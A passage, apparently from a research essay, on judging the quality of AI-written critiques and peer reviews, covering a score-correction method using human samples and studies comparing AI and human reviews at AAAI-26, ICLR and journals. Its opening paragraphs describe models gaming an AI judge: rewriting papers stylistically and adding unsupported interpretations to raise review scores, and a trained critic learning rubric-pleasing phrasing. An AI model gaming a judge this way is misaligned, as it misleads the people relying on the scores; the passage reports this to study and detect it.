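A critic can also exploit a judge's preferences. Baumann and colleagues gave a GPT model a paper and an AI review of it, and told it to rewrite the paper for a higher score. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a 10-point scale without any new experiments, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Some of the rise may reflect better explanations, since the rewriter knew what the reviewer had complained about. But the researchers found that most of the changes were stylistic, and the more substantive ones were mostly interpretations that the results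 didn't support.

Training can exploit a judge more thoroughly, because the critic makes thousands of attempts and learns from every score. Under the five-part rubric for comments, it could learn to name a section, propose a fix and sound encouraging whether or not the criticism mattered. PaperCritic's frequent use of "can you" may be a mild case of this. Defect detectors are also vulnerable, and Duan and Li warn that someone could train a model to write deficient reviews that their system doesn't catch. Researchers can test for this by having people rate critiques from different stages of training. If the judge's scores keep rising and the human ratings don't, the critic is probably learning to score well without writing better critiques.

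### Combining a judge with a human sample

Automated scores are cheap enough to cover every critique, while careful human ratings are usually affordable only for some. One can combine them as follows:

1. Researchers write out the main argument of the text under review, including its unstated assumptions.
2. A model splits each critique into points and quotes the claim or inference that each point attacks, or reports that it found none.
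3. The model scores the centrality and strength of every point.
4. People score a random sample of the critiques without seeing the model's scores, and correct the target where the model got it wrong.
5. The researchers use the differences in the sample to correct the automated average.

The model locates the target because a person can check a quoted passage much faster than they can search a long paper. People still need to check the model's choice, since the models that Ou and colleagues tested were worse at locating the target than experts, who often disagreed with each other. Some raters should look for the target without seeing the model's suggestion, in case it influences the raters who do see it.

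The correction is

corrected average = judge's average for all critiques + average of (human score − judge's score) in the sample

Suppose a judge scores 2,000 critiques, and the product of centrality and strength averages 0.40. In a random sample of 100 of these critiques, the judge's average is 0.41 and the human average is 0.29. The judge's average is 0.12 higher than the human average in the sample, so the corrected average for all 2,000 is 0.40 − 0.12, or 0.28.

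The judge's scores are useful here only if they correlate well with the human scores. Suppose both sets have a standard deviation of 0.35 and their correlation is 0.75. The differences between the judge's and human scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the corrected average has a margin of error of about ±0.05, compared with ±0.07 for the human sample alone. If the correlation were below 0.5, this simple correction would be less precise than using the human sample alone.

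Researchers should calculate the correction separately for each critic they compare. If the judge overrates model-written critiques by 0.2 and scores human-written ones accurately, a single correction would lower both groups' scores equally and leave the models' scores 0.2 too high relative to the humans'.

In a related check, Phan and colleagues examined 370 cases in which experts and the judge disagreed, then recalculated the results with the experts' labels. Human reviewers' recall improved relative to the models', but Reviewer2 remained the best automated system at finding flaws. It also moved up to first place on a separate measure of how well reviewers support their claims. A sample of disagreements can help explain why a judge goes wrong, but it isn't enough to make the correction above because it leaves out all the cases where the judge was right.

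The correction fixes average scores, not individual ones, so it doesn't help an author who receives a single critique. It also goes out of date. If developers use the judge to train a critic, the new critiques may exploit weaknesses in the judge that rarely showed up in the old sample, and people then need to rate a new sample.

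## Peer review in use: what authors and editors prefer

Authors and editors already read peer reviews carefully, because authors have to decide what to change and editors have to decide what to publish. Several research teams have asked authors, reviewers or editors to compare AI reviews with human ones, and the answers conflict. Whether those answers measure engagement also depends on the questions asked, because readers can find a review thorough, clear or useful even if it never addresses the paper's main claim.

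### An AI review for every paper at a conference

The largest test took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions. The organizers added one AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how the system worked:

1. GPT-5 received each paper both as a PDF and as text, because it misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF.
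2. In five separate stages, it looked for problems with the paper's story (including whether the evidence supports it), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the experiments and the mathematics, and search the web for related work.
3. It combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. Each was labeled as AI-written, and none gave a score or recommendation. Every paper also had at least two human reviews.

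Authors and committee members could then fill in a questionnaire about a review, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers received 5,834 responses and compared the averages for AI and human reviews on nine criteria. These are eight of the differences, with a minus sign where AI reviews did worse:

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
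| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggested useful improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggested useful improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Made technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Overemphasized minor issues | −0.38 |

UT Austin's information page for participants, *Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (2025), gives the aim as comparing "usefulness and factual accuracy", and the questionnaire fits that aim. None of its statements covered whether the review disputed a claim that the paper makes, or whether the paper's conclusion would still hold if the criticism were correct. The statement about minor issues comes closest to measuring how central a criticism is to the paper, and AI reviews did worst on it. A review can find technical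 errors without engaging the paper's main claim, because the errors may be in a side result that nothing else depends on.

The 320 usable written comments show the same pattern. The most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. One author who liked the review overall wrote that it leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". The system also left out some important problems it had found. In a test with planted errors, the stage that assessed significance caught 53% of the significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the final reviews.

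About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. When asked whether it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, 14% agreed and 56% disagreed. This question may be the most informative one in the survey, because a critique that refutes a paper's main claim ought to change a reader's evaluation. But most papers may have no flaw that would refute their main claim, and it is hard to know whether 14% is low without a matching figure for human reviews.

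The respondents knew which reviews were AI-written, and few people took part. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, or about one for every 40 papers. The overall averages also combine authors and committee members in different proportions, since authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review half a point lower than committee members did, the different proportions alone would give AI reviews an advantage of 0.18 points. They can't explain the whole result, because the researchers also compared the reviews within each group, and authors preferred the AI reviews by more than committee members did.

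Some of the human reviews may have been written with AI help. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that the pilot provides no information on whether the human reviewers used AI, and that more than half of researchers in a recent survey reported using AI tools while reviewing.

### Blind comparisons with expert reviews

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used human reviews of unusually high quality from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before journal submission. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The study covers all 124 eligible papers and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026.

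Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. The first time, it had no tools and followed the instructions given to the human reviewers. The second time, it had a prompt written for AI and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews. It first read each paper and listed the topics that applied to it, so that a paper without figures, for example, would not be judged on its figures.

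The AI review ranked above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and on every topic. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. King and Worthington also asked former editors of major journals to choose between reviews without knowing which was which. According to Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, three editors made 30 choices and picked the AI review 26 times. With so few choices, the true rate could be from 70% to 95%, but even 70% would be a clear preference.

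In *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026), the biologist Heng Li objects to both AI models and editors as judges of reviews. He cites Baumann and colleagues' argument that AI models think alike, so a GPT model may favour a Claude review for reasons that a person wouldn't share. He also argues that the editors couldn't assess a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its author or a dedicated reviewer would.

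King and Worthington anticipated part of the first objection. They chose a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether GPT-5.5 was responding to style, and checked each review's claims against the paper. They maintain that the AI reviews are better on every measure they could construct. Rewriting the human reviews addresses a preference for AI prose, but the judge and the AI reviewer could still share standards for what makes a good criticism.

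The editors' choices are better evidence on that point, since the editors are not models. This makes Li's second objection more important, and checking the claims answers only part of it. A low rate of incorrect claims is good evidence that the AI reviews seldom misread the papers. But the reviewer who corrected the school district's figure label made no incorrect claims either, and an editor who hasn't studied the report can't easily tell that the broken lottery matters far more than the label.

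The design also rewards breadth because it judges reviews topic by topic. This suits the reviews rapidPeer asks for, which cover the whole paper and help the author revise it. A reviewer who wrote two pages only on the broken lottery would do well on research design and lose on most other topics. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), a scientist's blog post, similarly concludes that the study shows AI can help improve papers, but that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers.

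Editors at a cardiology journal judged something closer to engagement in *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The study used 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted, and 41 new reviews produced with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in a common format to hide their origin, and two editors scored them from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. These included "focus", the relevance of the comments to the manuscript's core content, and "precision", how specific and accurate the criticism was.

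On a three-point scale, the AI reviews averaged 1.93 for focus and 1.90 for precision, while the human reviews averaged 1.68 and 1.44. These averages and their standard deviations imply that about 93% of the AI reviews and 68% of the human ones got full marks for focus, and about 90% and 44% for precision. So the editors thought nearly all of the AI reviews dealt with the core of the manuscript. But the scale doesn't distinguish a review that discusses the core content from one that finds the flaw in it, and the paper doesn't report whether the editors had read the manuscripts.

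Zancanaro and colleagues mainly measured whether a reviewer's recommendation matched the journal's final decision. The AI reviews matched it for 67.5% of the manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority view of the human reviewers. A match is weak evidence of engagement, because a reviewer can recommend rejection for a bad reason. The measure also favours the human reviewers, because the journal had their reports when it decided.

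By contrast, a comparison by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, based on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, favoured human reviewers. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reports raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT's. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. Detail is some evidence of specificity, because it is hard to write detailed comments without reading the paper. Variety is closer to thoroughness, and a reviewer could score well on it by raising ten different minor points.

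### What authors want from a review

Authors know their papers better than any editor, so Li gives more weight to studies in which authors or reviewers are the judges. One of these is *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026). The researchers invited 408 authors whose papers had gone through Review Commons, a service that reviews life-science preprints without deciding on publication. The authors received an additional review from qed, an AI tool that breaks a paper into a tree of claims and lists the gaps in the support for each.

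On average, the 109 authors who rated the reviews scored the human ones higher on five of seven qualities, and about the same on clarity and politeness. Two of the five, "critical" and "insightful", are close to engagement. "Critical" meant that a review accurately identified the most relevant gaps, and "insightful" meant that it showed a deep understanding of the research's goals and relevance. The qed format attaches every criticism to a claim, so it is clear what the criticism is about, but these authors still thought human reviewers were better at identifying the most relevant gaps.

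The comparison was uneven, though, because each author compared one AI review with all of their human reviews together, usually three. If each human reviewer had a 50% chance of naming the most important gap, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of three independent reviewers named it. The authors also knew which review was the AI's. Two of the three researchers founded qed and the third manages Review Commons, so they had interests on both sides of the comparison.

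On the most relevant questions, the cardiology editors preferred the AI reviews and the Review Commons authors preferred the human ones. This could be because the comparison was uneven, because only the editors were blind to the source of the reviews, or because authors notice when a criticism misses the point of their work and editors don't. A study in which authors rated single reviews without knowing who wrote them would help decide between these explanations.

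Authors also have a reason to prefer reviews they can easily address. The district could satisfy the figure-label reviewer in five minutes, while the broken-lottery reviewer gives it grounds to withdraw its conclusion. If the district rated both reviewers, it might give the better critique the lower score. Li accepts that this could distort authors' ratings, but thinks a long review that misses the core scientific issues is far worse for authors than a demanding one.

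At AAAI-26, only the human reviews came with scores, and authors whose papers failed in the first phase received the questionnaire along with the decision. Some may have rated the human reviews lower because those reviews had just led to their rejection. Biswas and colleagues checked thoroughness separately for accepted and rejected papers, and authors in both groups rated the AI reviews as more thorough. Resentment over rejection therefore can't fully explain the AI reviews' higher ratings, at least for thoroughness. At Review Commons, where neither kind of review came with a decision, authors preferred the human ones.

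When Lemberger and colleagues asked how AI reviews should be used, the most popular answer was for authors to check their own papers before submission. One respondent wanted a warning about the "stock critiques" that human reviewers might make. A generic critique could help here, because an author who expects to hear that the sample is too small can prepare an answer.

### AI feedback on human reviews

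In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive private feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 18,946 reviews received some. The system looked for vague comments, questions or confusions that the submitted paper already addressed, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

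The first two problems correspond to specificity and prior answers. The system did not address centrality, and the researchers designed it not to suggest new points. If a reviewer had corrected the figure label and missed the broken lottery, the system could at best have led them to write a clearer comment about the label. In practice, it rarely commented on misunderstandings, because it could do so only when the error was certain and it could quote the passage that proved it.

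Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% applies to cases where reviewers used the feedback and is not the average effect of offering it.

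The examples show how much the value of a revision can vary. One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, which was at least a question the paper hadn't answered. Another reviewer complained that a paper on image classification didn't cover other visual tasks. The system offered two sample questions about extending the method, and the reviewer pasted them verbatim. This gave the author something to respond to, but the reviewer's objection hadn't changed.

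In the trial, authors' rebuttals averaged 855 words when the reviewer had been selected for feedback and 807 words otherwise. Reviewers' replies averaged 116 and 110 words, respectively. Thakkar and colleagues see this as a sign of greater engagement between authors and reviewers. Because selection was random, the feedback probably caused the difference, but this doesn't show that the discussion became more relevant. Length can reveal little about relevance, as John Searle's one-footnote reply to a serious objection shows. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

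### Rebuttals and revisions as evidence

The content of a rebuttal could show more than its length, because the author has to say what is wrong with each criticism or admit that it is right. An evaluator could sort the answers by what they suggest about the critique:

| The author's answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "We never claimed that." | The critique may be a straw man |
| "We explain this in the methods section." | The reviewer may have missed an answer |
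| "Thank you, we have corrected the label." | The point is correct but probably minor |
| "We repeated the analysis and the effect is smaller." | The critique reached a claim that matters |

Authors want their papers accepted, so when they concede a criticism, that is better evidence about its merit than when they reject it. If the district concedes that principals moved classes after the draw, the reviewer was almost certainly right. If it replies that the moves made no difference, someone has to check whether that is true. Authors may also agree to pointless changes to please a reviewer, so their agreement to a small request is weak evidence that the request had merit.

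The AAAI-26 process could supply some of this evidence, since authors whose papers reached the second phase could respond to every review, including the AI one. But Li points out that they didn't have to answer the AI review point by point. An author who skipped a criticism may have found it irrelevant or had no good answer.

Requiring an answer to every point would remove that ambiguity but make more work for authors. Li has seen AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper. At 20 minutes each, answering 30 would take ten hours, even if only one of them mattered. *AI-assisted peer review*, a 2026 survey of the literature, also describes a measurable shift of work from reviewers to authors. Li complains more broadly that nobody has tested how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle, in which authors must respond and editors decide.

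Revisions could provide a further check. King and Worthington did not measure whether either kind of review led to better papers, but a service like rapidPeer would be a good place to do so. Authors there receive comments before submitting to a journal, so no editor is forcing them to comply, and their changes are more likely to reflect their own judgement. Researchers could randomly give authors a human review, an AI review in the same format or no review. Experts who didn't know which group an author was in could then record whether each author had weakened a main claim, run a missing analysis or only edited the text.
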